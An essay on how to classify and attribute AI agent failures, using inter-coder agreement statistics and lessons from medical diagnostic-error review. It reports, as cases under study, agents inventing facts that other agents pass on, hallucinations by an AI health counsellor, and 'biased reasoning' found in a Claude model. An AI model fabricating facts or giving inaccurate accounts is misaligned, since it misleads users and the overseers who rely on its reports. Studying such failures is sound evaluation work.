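A rule can also decide who gets the blame. Suppose one agent in a team invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tells coders to choose the earliest step with an error that someone could have acted on and that led to the failure, which here means blaming the agent that invented the fact. Coders within each project could agree perfectly with one another even though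 the two projects blamed different agents. In a dispute, both sides should see such rules before they see the cases.

Coders also need an "undetermined" option. Chen and colleagues examined an earlier collection of 184 failures whose records contained only the agents' outputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of these failures, developers could not reliably tell from the outputs which agent or step was responsible.

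"Undetermined" should be separate from "both". Li and colleagues label a failure "mixed" when an agent and its surroundings caused it together, but also when the evidence doesn't show which was mainly responsible. Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures received this label, and readers can't tell from it alone which meaning applies. Coders may also use "undetermined" to avoid hard cases. Leaving those cases out of the agreement calculation makes agreement look better than it is, so the report should include their number.

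A pilot round shows where the definitions fail. In the pilot for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. The researchers rewrote the rules and froze them. Later, a second annotator coded 150 of the GitHub failures without seeing the existing labels or any model's suggestions. Kappa was 0.71 for whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible, and 0.65 for the type of failure. This annotator had practised on a separate set of cases, which matters because coders who have already discussed a case may remember the agreed answer.

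In the main round, coders should work alone and submit their labels before any discussion, because once they have talked, their agreement partly reflects who was more persuasive. They should also know as little as possible about the outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 debates between models that had ended with the right answer. An annotation process with no information about the outcome found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Someone who searches a failed transcript for a fault will therefore nearly always find one, whether or not it caused the failure. Some outcomes, such as a missing folder, can't be hidden from coders, but the case file can leave out how much the user lost and which side submitted the case.

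Pitre and colleagues also had a good way to look for missing categories. Annotators described 200 failures in their own words before seeing the taxonomy. About 93% of the errors they described fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed categories.

### Cohen's kappa on 100 failures

In this example with invented numbers, a developer's coder and a user's coder independently give each of the same 100 failures one main label.

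| Developer's coder | User's coder: slip | User's coder: gap | User's coder: fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Gap | 2 | 18 | 10 | 30 |
| Fabrication | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 25 | 53 | 100 |

The coders agree on the 20 + 18 + 18 = 56 failures on the diagonal, or 56%. Some of that agreement would happen even if their labels had nothing to do with the cases. The developer's coder writes "slip" for 50% of failures and the user's coder for 22%, so by chance both would write it for 0.50 × 0.22 = 11%. The same calculation gives 7.5% for gaps and 10.6% for fabrications, so total chance agreement is 29.1%.

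Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.56 − 0.291) / (1 − 0.291) ≈ 0.38

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. These two coders achieved about 38% of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.52.

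A single agreement figure for all three categories can hide differences between them. When we compare each category with the other two combined, kappa is 0.53 for gaps, 0.36 for slips and 0.29 for fabrications. The coders agree least about fabrications, the category that matters most to the user.

### Disagreement that runs one way

For 25 failures, the developer's coder chose "slip" and the user's coder chose "fabrication"; the reverse never happened. From the same 100 cases, the developer could report 20 fabrications and the user's side could report 53.

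Kappa doesn't show this. Suppose the coders still agreed on the same 56 failures, but their disagreements were split as evenly as possible: 13 and 12 between slip and fabrication, 4 and 3 between slip and gap, and 6 and 6 between gap and fabrication. Kappa would then be about 0.34, slightly lower than for the one-sided table. When two coders favour different labels, the agreement expected by chance is lower (29.1% for the one-sided table, 33.8% for the even one), so the same 56% agreement gives a higher kappa.

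A symmetry test looks at the direction of the disagreements. For each pair of categories, it compares the number of disagreements in one direction with the number in the other. If the coders differ only at random, the two numbers should be about equal. Bowker's version of the test adds up the imbalances:

χ² = (5 − 2)²/(5 + 2) + (25 − 0)²/(25 + 0) + (10 − 2)²/(10 + 2) ≈ 1.3 + 25 + 5.3 = 31.6

With three categories, balanced coders would produce a total above 7.8 only 5% of the time, and a total of 31.6 or more less than once in a million tries. Nearly all of the 31.6 comes from slips and fabrications. With only two categories, this calculation is called McNemar's test.

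The result shows that the coders lean in different directions, but not who is right or why. The developer's coder may be lenient, or the user's harsh. The cases may also be defective, as Beesetty discovered. The model that inspected the maths answers found compositional collapse 1.81 times as often as native speakers of the problems' eleven languages did. The ratio was 4.18 in one round of two problems and 1.17 outside it. The Bengali and Chinese translations in that round were missing an essential clause, so the models were solving a different problem from the one the reference answer was for. Someone should therefore read the 25 disputed failures before accusing either coder of bias.

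### More coders, missing labels and rare categories

Cohen's kappa needs two coders who have both labelled every case. Fleiss' kappa allows more coders, and Krippendorff's alpha also tolerates missing labels. Alpha is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same case that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the cases. A case with only one label forms no pairs, so it drops out. For ordered categories, such as minor, serious and severe, alpha can count a large difference more heavily than a small one.

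In the table of 100 failures, observed disagreement is 0.44. The two coders together used "slip" 72 times, "gap" 55 times and "fabrication" 73 times, and the probability that two labels drawn at random from these 200 differ is about 0.665. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/0.665, or about 0.34. It is lower than kappa because it pools the labels, which removes the advantage kappa gives to coders with different habits. But alpha still doesn't show which way the coders disagree.

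Rare categories can make both statistics look surprisingly low. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that diagnose faults in microservices, the small programs that make up a large online application. One annotator labelled the errors in the agents' reasoning, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected 180 of the annotations. The reviewers agreed on 97.2% of them, yet kappa was only 0.53.

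Both reviewers accepted nearly every annotation, so chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement, leaving only six percentage points for them to improve on it. The published figures imply that both accepted 172 annotations, both rejected 3, and they disagreed on 5. If they had also disagreed on one of the 3 they both rejected, kappa would have fallen to about 0.38. So the kappa of 0.53 doesn't show that the reviewers were careless. Nor does 97.2% agreement show that they could recognise a wrong label, because there were so few to find.

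Knowing violations will usually cause the same problem, because most files of AI failures contain few of them. For the reliability test, researchers can include more suspected cases, as long as they don't use that sample to estimate how common violations are. They should also publish the full table of counts.

Accepting someone else's label is easier than choosing one. In a separate check, two of the researchers on the microservice study independently coded 154 failed diagnoses and assigned identical sets of codes to 144 of them (93.5%). They chose the codes themselves, with no proposed labels to approve, but they had written the codebook together. The paper gives no kappa for this check.

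### What studies of AI failures have found

MAST, a widely cited taxonomy of 14 ways in which systems of cooperating models fail, has one of the highest published agreement figures, a kappa of 0.88. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), its creators developed it from 150 transcripts with the help of expert annotators. They reached this agreement after refining the categories. It shows that people who have worked out a set of categories can apply them consistently, but not that a newcomer with only the written definitions could.

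Luan and colleagues measured agreement earlier, before a fourth person settled the final labels. Three coders practised on examples and then labelled 536 failures independently. Fleiss' kappa was 0.574 for choosing exactly the same set of categories. Among individual categories, agreement was lowest for "repeated or stalled progress", at 0.374, because coders found it hard to say when a retry becomes a failure. Under the codebook, repetition counts only after the transcript has shown that the current plan can't work. One justified retry, or a retry with new information, doesn't count.

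They also report a kappa of 0.62 for the single main category, which is difficult to reconcile with their other figures. Pairs of coders chose the same main category 90% of the time. Together, the two figures imply chance agreement of about 73%, which is possible only if most of the labels fell into one category. But no main category has more than 38% of the cases in the final record, and the fourth coder's changes seem too few to explain the difference.

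Chen and colleagues had three annotators identify the agent and the step responsible for each of 220 failures. Before the annotators discussed their labels, agreement (alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The step is probably harder to identify because a long transcript has many more steps than agents. But Chen and colleagues write that they divided the cases evenly among the annotators in the first round, so it is unclear how many cases more than one person labelled.

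The experts who annotated MP-Bench, a set of 289 transcripts, disagreed much more. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked every step they thought had helped to cause a failure, without discussing their answers. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. These percentages exclude steps that nobody marked, on which the experts agreed, so they aren't comparable with an overall agreement rate. The same figures imply that when one expert marked a step, any given colleague also marked it about 48% of the time.

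| Study | What the coders decided | When agreement was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failure modes | After refining the categories | κ = 0.88 |
| Luan and colleagues | Exact set of categories | Before adjudication | κ = 0.574 (weakest single category 0.374) |
| Chen and colleagues | Responsible agent; responsible step | Before discussion | α = 0.72; α = 0.64 |
| MP-Bench | Which steps helped to cause the failure | No discussion took place | All three marked 16.2% of flagged steps |
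| Lu and colleagues | Whether to accept an existing label | Before adjudication | 97.2% agreement, κ = 0.53 |
| Li and colleagues | Source of the failure; type of failure | Before adjudication, with a frozen codebook | κ = 0.71; κ = 0.65 |

A headline agreement figure can also mislead when it describes the average of several coders' labels rather than one coder's. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three students label 608 answers using eight types of confabulation, including "knowledge gap". The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.605 for a single student's labels and 0.821 for the average of all three. A company that plans to use one coder per case should expect the lower reliability.

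Raters can also agree on a failure's category but disagree on its severity. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) reports kappas of 0.80 for the category of a defect and 0.46 for its severity. The check covered only 18 defects, so both figures are rough, but anyone whose codebook includes severity should measure agreement on it separately.

### Why developers and users might still disagree

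None of these studies compared a developer's coder with a user's coder, and no coder had to pay or receive a refund because of a label. Most of the coders were researchers or engineers who had practised with the same guidance, and shared training raises agreement even when everyone learns the same mistake from it.

Coders from the same profession can still disagree. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl et al., 2026) examines clinical notes that a model rewrote for patients. In one note, the model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts, which leaves out intentions and behaviour. Three psychiatrists from the research team coded such errors independently, and their alpha before discussion was 0.64, just below the commonly recommended minimum of 0.67. A patient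 reading the note might not have noticed the change.

Developers can also apply a stricter standard than users would. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), two developers checked an AI health counsellor's statements and reached a kappa of 0.58. They often agreed that a statement was fine, but agreed much less on which statements were wrong. Under their strict rule, advice to eat protein-rich food counted as a hallucination if it mentioned nuts or yoghurt and the database didn't, though few users would complain about such advice. When they stopped counting these cases, the hallucination rate fell to 11%.

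To find out whether developers and users agree, researchers would need three groups of coders: the developer's staff, people who use the product, and people with no stake in the result. Each group should have perhaps eight members, because with only one coder per group, researchers couldn't separate the group's view from that person's habits. Someone outside the first two groups would train everyone on the same codebook. Working independently, two coders from each group would then label each of about 200 real failures, so each person would label about 50. The researchers could then measure agreement within each group as well as between groups.

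The study should also randomize two conditions. Coders would see only the transcript for half of the cases, and would also see the logs and rerun results for the other half. Half of the coders in each group would be told, truthfully, that the developer will pay compensation for every failure they label a fabrication.

If coders disagree as much within groups as between them, the codebook is probably unclear. If they agree within groups but not between them, the groups are applying different standards. A difference that shrinks when everyone sees the logs comes at least partly from unequal access to information, and one that grows when money depends on the label comes at least partly from financial interest. The researchers should decide on these comparisons, including the symmetry test, before they see any labels.

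Two hundred cases is close to the minimum. If 70% of the disputes between slip and fabrication go in the same direction, a simple test needs about 47 such disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. These disputes made up 25 of every 100 cases in the invented table, so 47 of them would take about 188 cases. The actual requirement would be higher, because one coder's labels tend to lean the same way from case to case.

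### Language models as coders

A language model can label thousands of failures for less than people would cost, and it can be very reliable on simple questions. In Beesetty's study, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed almost perfectly with native speakers about whether an answer was right (kappa 0.932), but agreement about whether a wrong answer was a case of compositional collapse was barely better than chance (kappa 0.093).

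People could apply the category fairly consistently. A second native speaker for each language judged the wrong answers again, and the two sets of human judgements agreed with a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 cases where the second speaker gave a definite label. The model's lower agreement came mostly from its instructions. The people had received a narrower definition, an example and a yes-or-no question. When Beesetty gave the same model exactly those instructions, its agreement with the second speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. A company that has tested a model coder should therefore retest it whenever somebody rewrites the prompt.

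The agreement test also needs to cover every category. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people reached a kappa of 0.906, which suggests that the categories were clear. Two model judges labelled 600 outputs and agreed on 71.3% of them. They agreed on 90.3% of the outputs in the "no failure" category, but on only 7.7% for needless calculation after the right answer, and on none for an early error that silently spreads through the later steps. The last two categories require a judge to follow the reasoning closely, as a coder must when deciding between a slip and a bad plan.

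*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) found a similar difference between noticing a problem and naming it. A model judge caught 92% of the hallucinations that people had identified in agents' transcripts, but in 32 cases the judge and the people both saw a hallucination and disagreed about its type or location. Some of this disagreement is probably not model error, since the paper accepts that two qualified reviewers could disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a wrong inference.

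Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The two model judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25% to 29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. But when the judges disagreed about whether an answer was right, people also disagreed in 27% of cases, more than eight times as often as when the judges agreed. A company could therefore send the cases its models disagree on to human coders, along with a random sample of the others to catch shared errors.

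*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to investigate why a model coder performs badly. Two people who didn't help write the reference labels follow the same instructions as the model. If they make the same kinds of errors as the model, the task is probably ambiguous, and a better model won't help much. If they do well, the problem is more likely the model or its prompt.

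A user has good reason to object to a conflict of interest if the developer's model decides whether the developer's product fabricated something. The parties could instead agree on another company's model, and on its instructions, before using it on the disputed cases.

### Keeping disagreement as data

Disagreement about failures can carry useful information, according to In and colleagues, but researchers often treat it as noise and replace it with a majority vote. In their example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, while another thinks starting with code is acceptable, so they blame different steps even though neither has misread the transcript. The team therefore keeps every expert's reasons and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, which gives developers an order in which to investigate.

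Some disagreements are just mistakes, and so are some unanimous labels. In *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth coder could overrule the other three. The fourth coder changed 23 of the 210 records on which all three had agreed completely, and across all the cases added 123 category labels that none of them had given. We can't be sure these decisions were all right, since nobody checked them independently.

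A coder who overlooked a line in the log should correct the label, but if two coders read the same line and apply different standards, both labels should stay on the record. The file should include each coder's original label, the evidence and reason for it, and the date of any later change. An adjudicator still has to give a user waiting for a refund one answer, but readers can see from the original labels how contested it was.

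Both labels could be correct for all 25 failures that the developer's coder called slips and the user's coder called fabrications. If the form had asked separately about the error rate and about the model's support for its answer, the coders might have agreed on all 25. Any remaining disagreement would have been about something they could check, such as the number of correct reruns or the documents the model had seen.

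## What medicine learned from reviewing diagnostic errors

Doctors have classified one another's failures from written records for decades, and their disagreements resemble those over AI failures. A medical record is a little like a transcript in that it shows what the patient reported, which tests the doctor ordered and what the doctor concluded, but little of the reasoning in between. A reviewer reads it months later, usually knowing what the illness turned out to be, and decides whether the diagnosis was an error.

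### From wrong diagnoses to missed opportunities

*Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "diagnostic error" changed. An early definition covered any diagnosis that later information showed to be wrong, missed or delayed. By that standard, a doctor who diagnoses flu on the first day of what proves to be meningitis has made an error, even if no sign yet distinguished the two. Later researchers looked for failures in the diagnostic process, and then for missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available, whether or not the patient was harmed. Under this last definition, the flu diagnosis is an error only if the history, examination or tests gave the doctor reason to suspect meningitis.

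The newer definition also separates whether an error occurred from who made it. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) applies it to opportunities missed by the doctor, the care team, the wider system or the patient. This fits the evidence that most diagnostic errors have several causes. Separating the two questions may also help with reporting. Khan and colleagues note that people still often blame diagnostic errors on a doctor's lack of skill or intellect, which makes doctors reluctant to report them.

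A coder can apply the same test to the assistant's answer that gave 1973 as the bridge's date. If the user had attached the leaflet that gives 1937, the assistant had an opportunity to get the date right. If nothing in the session gave the date and the model had never learned it, the only opportunity it missed was to abstain.

### The Safer Dx instrument

Al-Mutairi and colleagues developed Safer Dx, a questionnaire for reviewing medical records, because reviewers in their earlier work had reached only fair agreement despite extensive training. Eleven of the original version's 12 items cover the diagnostic process, such as whether the patient's history suggested another diagnosis that the doctor didn't consider, whether anyone failed to act on warning signs, and whether the doctor misinterpreted a test. On the last item, reviewers judge whether, in view of all this, there was a diagnostic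 error. They rate each item from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree), and a rating of 1 to 3 on the last item counts as an error.

The revised version has 13 items and a seven-point scale that runs the other way, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first 12 items have no score of their own and only prepare the reviewer to answer the thirteenth, so two reviewers can answer all 12 identically and still reach different conclusions.

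*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) used a seven-point scale. A score of 5 or more on the last item meant an error, 3 or 4 meant "unsure", and 1 or 2 meant no error. A slight lean towards an error therefore counted as an error, while a slight lean against it counted as unsure. The two reviewers took unsure cases and disagreements to a meeting with senior internists, and consulted other specialists if necessary.

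Reviewers using Safer Dx can't avoid hindsight completely. The definition limits them to what the doctor could have known, but some of the original items refer to the final diagnosis, such as whether the doctor's list of possibilities included it. The reviewer in the validation study could also read up to a year of later records. Reviewers need to know the correct diagnosis to recognise a wrong one, but they don't need to know how badly the patient fared.

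### Finding the step that failed

Once reviewers have confirmed an error, they can use the DEER taxonomy (Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research) to identify where in the diagnostic process it occurred. DEER divides diagnosis into seven stages: access to care, history-taking, physical examination, testing, assessment, referral and follow-up. Each stage has its own list of possible failures, and reviewers can select several.

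One of the Swiss patients described by Marx and colleagues arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with bloody blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood test had also raised the possibility of a clot, so when the patient deteriorated overnight, they suspected a clot in the lungs. The real cause was necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection of deeper tissue, and the patient needed emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers found failures in the examination, where the doctors had misinterpreted the leg and given it too little weight, and in the assessment, where they had favoured a competing diagnosis and failed to recognise the urgency. The reviewers recorded no failure in testing, so more scans would be unlikely to fix the problems they found.

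Errors in this study had an average of 6.7 contributing factors. The most common, in 40 of 52 patients, was a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis, which nearly restates the error. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, a study of people with suspected COVID-19, has the same problem. After adjustment for other faults, only problems with clinical assessment were still associated with diagnostic error. The study estimates that eliminating these assessment problems would prevent 79% of errors, with a confidence interval from 56% to 102%, although preventing more than 100% is impossible.

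A list of seven factors doesn't show which to fix first. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* (Ey, Kollias and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates primary errors from resultant ones. In its example, a junior doctor mistakes necrotising fasciitis for a milder infection and so doesn't call the consultant urgently. The late call is a communication error, but a communication workshop wouldn't have prevented it, because the doctor saw nothing urgent to communicate. People classifying AI failures also have to decide which error is primary when one agent invents a fact and another passes it on.

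### Accuracy and agreement

To validate Safer Dx, Al-Mutairi and colleagues had one physician apply it to 389 primary-care records from a US veterans' hospital. At least two earlier reviewers had identified errors in 129 of them, but the physician didn't know which. Using the instrument, the physician found 71% of the earlier errors (sensitivity) and cleared 90% of the error-free records (specificity), for an accuracy of 84%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with other doctors who had read the same records. The published figures imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62.

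A reviewer's flags are less reliable where errors are rarer. A third of the 389 records contained an error. If only 5% did, a reviewer with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 13% of records, more than twice the true error rate, and only 27% of those flags would be right.

In English general practice, errors really are about that rare. Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, had pairs of doctors independently review 2,064 consultations at 21 practices. The doctors decided whether each consultation contained no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis or a possible missed opportunity. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies.

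Most of that agreement was about consultations in which nothing had gone wrong. At least one reviewer saw a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, but both saw one in only 35 (16.9%). Kappa falls to about 0.25 if we combine the other two categories and recalculate it from the published counts. Practice didn't obviously help. Between the first and second halves of the reviews, overall agreement rose from 76% to 83%, while agreement on missed opportunities fell from 20% to 13%, though the counts are small.

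The pairs then discussed the consultations that either reviewer had flagged, though they did not have to agree. They dropped about half of their suspicions. At least one reviewer still saw a missed opportunity in 105 consultations, and both did in 89 of those (84.8%), or 4.3% of all the consultations. Both called the missed opportunity likely or certain in only 32 of the 89. Nobody had recorded the joint decision at the time for 56 of the discussed cases, so the lead reviewer reconstructed it from notes. Using the original independent ratings for those cases lowers the total from 89 to 80.

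Marx and colleagues found a similar pattern with the revised instrument. Two internists reviewed 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals and agreed on 86.2% of them. Kappa was 0.43, but Gwet's AC1, a related measure that falls less when a category is rare, was 0.84. These values are usually labelled moderate and almost perfect agreement, respectively. The counts are more informative than either statistic. Of the 52 patients with an error in the final results, both reviewers had independently identified only 18.

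After discussion, the reviewers classified 32 of their 48 disagreements as errors and 16 as non-errors. The paper reports that the two cases both reviewers were unsure about also became non-errors, but that would leave 50 patients with errors. The published total of 52 fits only if those two cases were classified as errors.

### Reviewers who know how it ended

Hindsight bias makes people who know the result of a decision judge the result as more foreseeable or the decision as worse. Some researchers call the second effect outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it with medical decisions and gambles. People rated the same thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked felt that the outcome shouldn't count. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome therefore probably won't be enough to prevent the bias.

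Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the severity of an injury affects how anaesthetists judge the care that led to it. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient, and wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 anaesthetists who rated the care didn't know the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Some of the lost "appropriate" ratings may have become "impossible to judge", which raters could also choose, but the care was the same in both versions.

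A newer experiment added a group that was not told the outcome. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 191 Dutch physicians to versions of four cases that ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. The table shows how many rated the care as adequate in the three cases where the ending affected the ratings.

| Case, and quality of care as defined beforehand | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
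|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal case, a bad outcome made good care look inadequate. In the chest-pain case, a good outcome made poor care look better, while a bad one changed little. In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. More experienced physicians were no less susceptible. If AI coders behave like this, they will be too harsh on reasonable outputs that happened to cause damage and too lenient on reckless ones that caused none.

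Knowing the outcome can even change what reviewers see. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest X-rays differently from those who don't.

Knowing the outcome also affects how reviewers explain a diagnosis. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 physicians eight cases and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases were present in the doctor's reasoning. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. Their agreement on individual biases was at or barely above chance, with kappas from 0.000 to 0.044.

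That should caution anyone who reads an agent's reasoning after an accident and calls it biased. Anthropic had a better basis for finding "biased reasoning" in Claude Mythos 5 because it could compare the model's judgements with those of separate copies.

### From what happened to what the doctor was thinking

Reviewers agree less about whether an adverse event was preventable than about whether it occurred. For *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues had a Dutch hospital committee re-review 50 records of patients who had died, without access to its earlier conclusions. An adverse event was an unintended outcome that was caused by care and led to disability or death. When a different specialist did the second review, agreement (kappa) was 0.66 on whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.03 on whether it was preventable.

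The second figure rests on about 11 events, and its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.55. When the same specialist reviewed a record again, kappa for preventability was 0.64, which would suggest that each specialist applied a consistent personal standard. But the paper reports raw agreement of 57% for the same comparison, and kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. Klein and colleagues blame the disagreement on the lack of a clear definition of "preventable".

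A 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, in which doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, shows how much the meaning of "preventable" can vary. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that the doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but that only 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". The first figure is nearly four times the second, although the same reviewers were judging the same records. The study estimated that medical errors cause 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year nationally, well below the estimate in *To Err Is Human*.

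A commentary in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) questioned the reviewers' neutrality. It argued that doctors had by then heard the alarming earlier numbers, and that many reviewers probably wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things weren't so bad. It offered no direct evidence of this, and conceded that the 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study. Still, a developer's staff would invite the same suspicion if they reviewed their own model.

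Arranged by question, the agreement figures mostly fall as reviewers have to infer more:

| What reviewers decided | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether care had caused an adverse event | Klein and colleagues | 0.66 |
| Whether there was a diagnostic error | Marx and colleagues | 0.43 |
| Whether there was a missed opportunity | Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues (recalculated) | 0.25 |
| Whether an adverse event was preventable | Klein and colleagues | 0.03 |
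| Which cognitive biases were present | Zwaan and colleagues | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Which kind of non-technical error occurred | Ey and colleagues | 0.79 to 0.92 |

The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their records, their reviewers and how common errors were. The last row also doesn't fit the pattern. Ey and colleagues had two reviewers classify surgical deaths by failures of decision-making, situational awareness, communication and leadership, which sound at least as mental as cognitive biases. But the reviewers worked from 50 written examples of such errors and from summaries by senior surgeons who had already flagged a concern, so they may partly have been agreeing on what the surgeons had written.

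The written examples probably helped too. After they were added, agreement rose on five of six measures and fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on the sixth, situational awareness. However, the researchers changed one reviewer and all of the cases at the same time.

Reviewers can classify a failure of judgement fairly consistently if the category describes something visible in the record, such as "did not act on the abnormal result". They can't see from the record whether a doctor "anchored on the first diagnosis", because a doctor can also stay with a first diagnosis for good reasons. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues point out that case notes often omit the context needed to tell what the clinician was thinking.

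Not knowing what the doctor was thinking is only one reason reviewers disagree. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), 1,038 doctors diagnosed identical written cases, so they had no colleague's thinking to reconstruct. Their agreement was still only 0.48 by Krippendorff's alpha. If doctors disagree this much about the right diagnosis, they will also disagree about whether somebody missed it.

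### What patients and records each miss

Comparisons between patients' reports and clinicians' reviews are the closest medical parallel to a dispute between users and developers. In the best-known one, Weissman, Schneider and colleagues (2008) interviewed 998 people after they left hospitals in Massachusetts. Physicians who reviewed both the interviews and the medical records found at least one adverse event in 23% of the interviews but only 11% of the records.

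The interviews revealed 21 serious and preventable events missing from the records, according to *Patients reveal adverse events in the hospital that are not documented*, a US government summary. In nine of them, symptoms appeared after the patient had gone home. A developer's log similarly misses what happens if a user closes the chat and relies on a wrong date from it the following week.

The records also contained events that the interviews missed. *Comparing physicians' and patients' reporting on adverse reactions in randomized trials* reports a kappa of 0.20 for agreement between the two sources on all adverse events and 0.33 on serious ones. If the first figure refers to whether each patient had any event, about 5% of patients had one in both sources, 18% only in the interview and 6% only in the record. Roughly half of the patients with an event in their records would then have reported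 none in their interviews. Some presumably never learned of the event. The same article cites a cancer study in which patients and clinicians agreed more about reactions that others could observe than about subjective ones.

Physicians accept most, but not all, of what patients report. In another Massachusetts survey, by Zhu and colleagues, 29% of 2,582 patients reported negative effects of their hospital care. *Patient safety in primary care* reports that physicians classed 71% of these as adverse events. The remaining reports weren't necessarily false. Khan and colleagues caution that patients and clinicians may differ about what counts as an error, and a patient can have a real grievance that falls outside the physicians' definition.

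Staff reports miss many adverse events. *Patient safety in primary care* cites one study in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of them. It also cites a study of 113 Swedish malpractice claims over deaths or serious injuries, where medical officers had reported only 20% of the cases to the national authority. Patients or their families made the claims, so even in severe cases their complaint was often the only sign of harm that reached anyone outside the organization.

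Different methods may also find entirely different events. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* compared five methods, including a patient survey, pharmacists' reports and a review of records. The survey found the most events, and no two methods found the same event. The lack of overlap is less surprising given that the researchers reviewed only 150 records from 4,095 patients.

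### What carries over to AI failures

Of the practices that could transfer, hiding the outcome has the best experimental support. Coders can also make some judgements before seeing the correct answer. For example, a coder can read the bridge transcript and decide whether anything in it supports 1973 before learning that the right year is 1937. If the file also includes cases the AI answered correctly, coders can't assume that every case contains a fault.

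When the outcome is part of the failure, as with deleted files, a company can use Caplan and colleagues' method to measure how the outcome affects coders' labels. Half of the coders would read that the user lost everything, and the other half would read that a backup restored the files within an hour. If the first group chooses "knowing violation" more often, the label partly reflects the damage.

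Using several independent reviewers also helps. With the Safer Dx figures and errors in 5% of cases, requiring two reviewers to flag a case would raise the share of correct flags from 27% to about 73% if their mistakes were independent, but the pair would find only half of the errors. Real reviewers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Discussion between reviewers does not replace independent review. Two people who discuss a case usually end up agreeing, but another pair may well reach a different verdict. Klein and colleagues cite a study in which discussion raised kappa between different pairs of reviewers only from 0.36 to 0.40.

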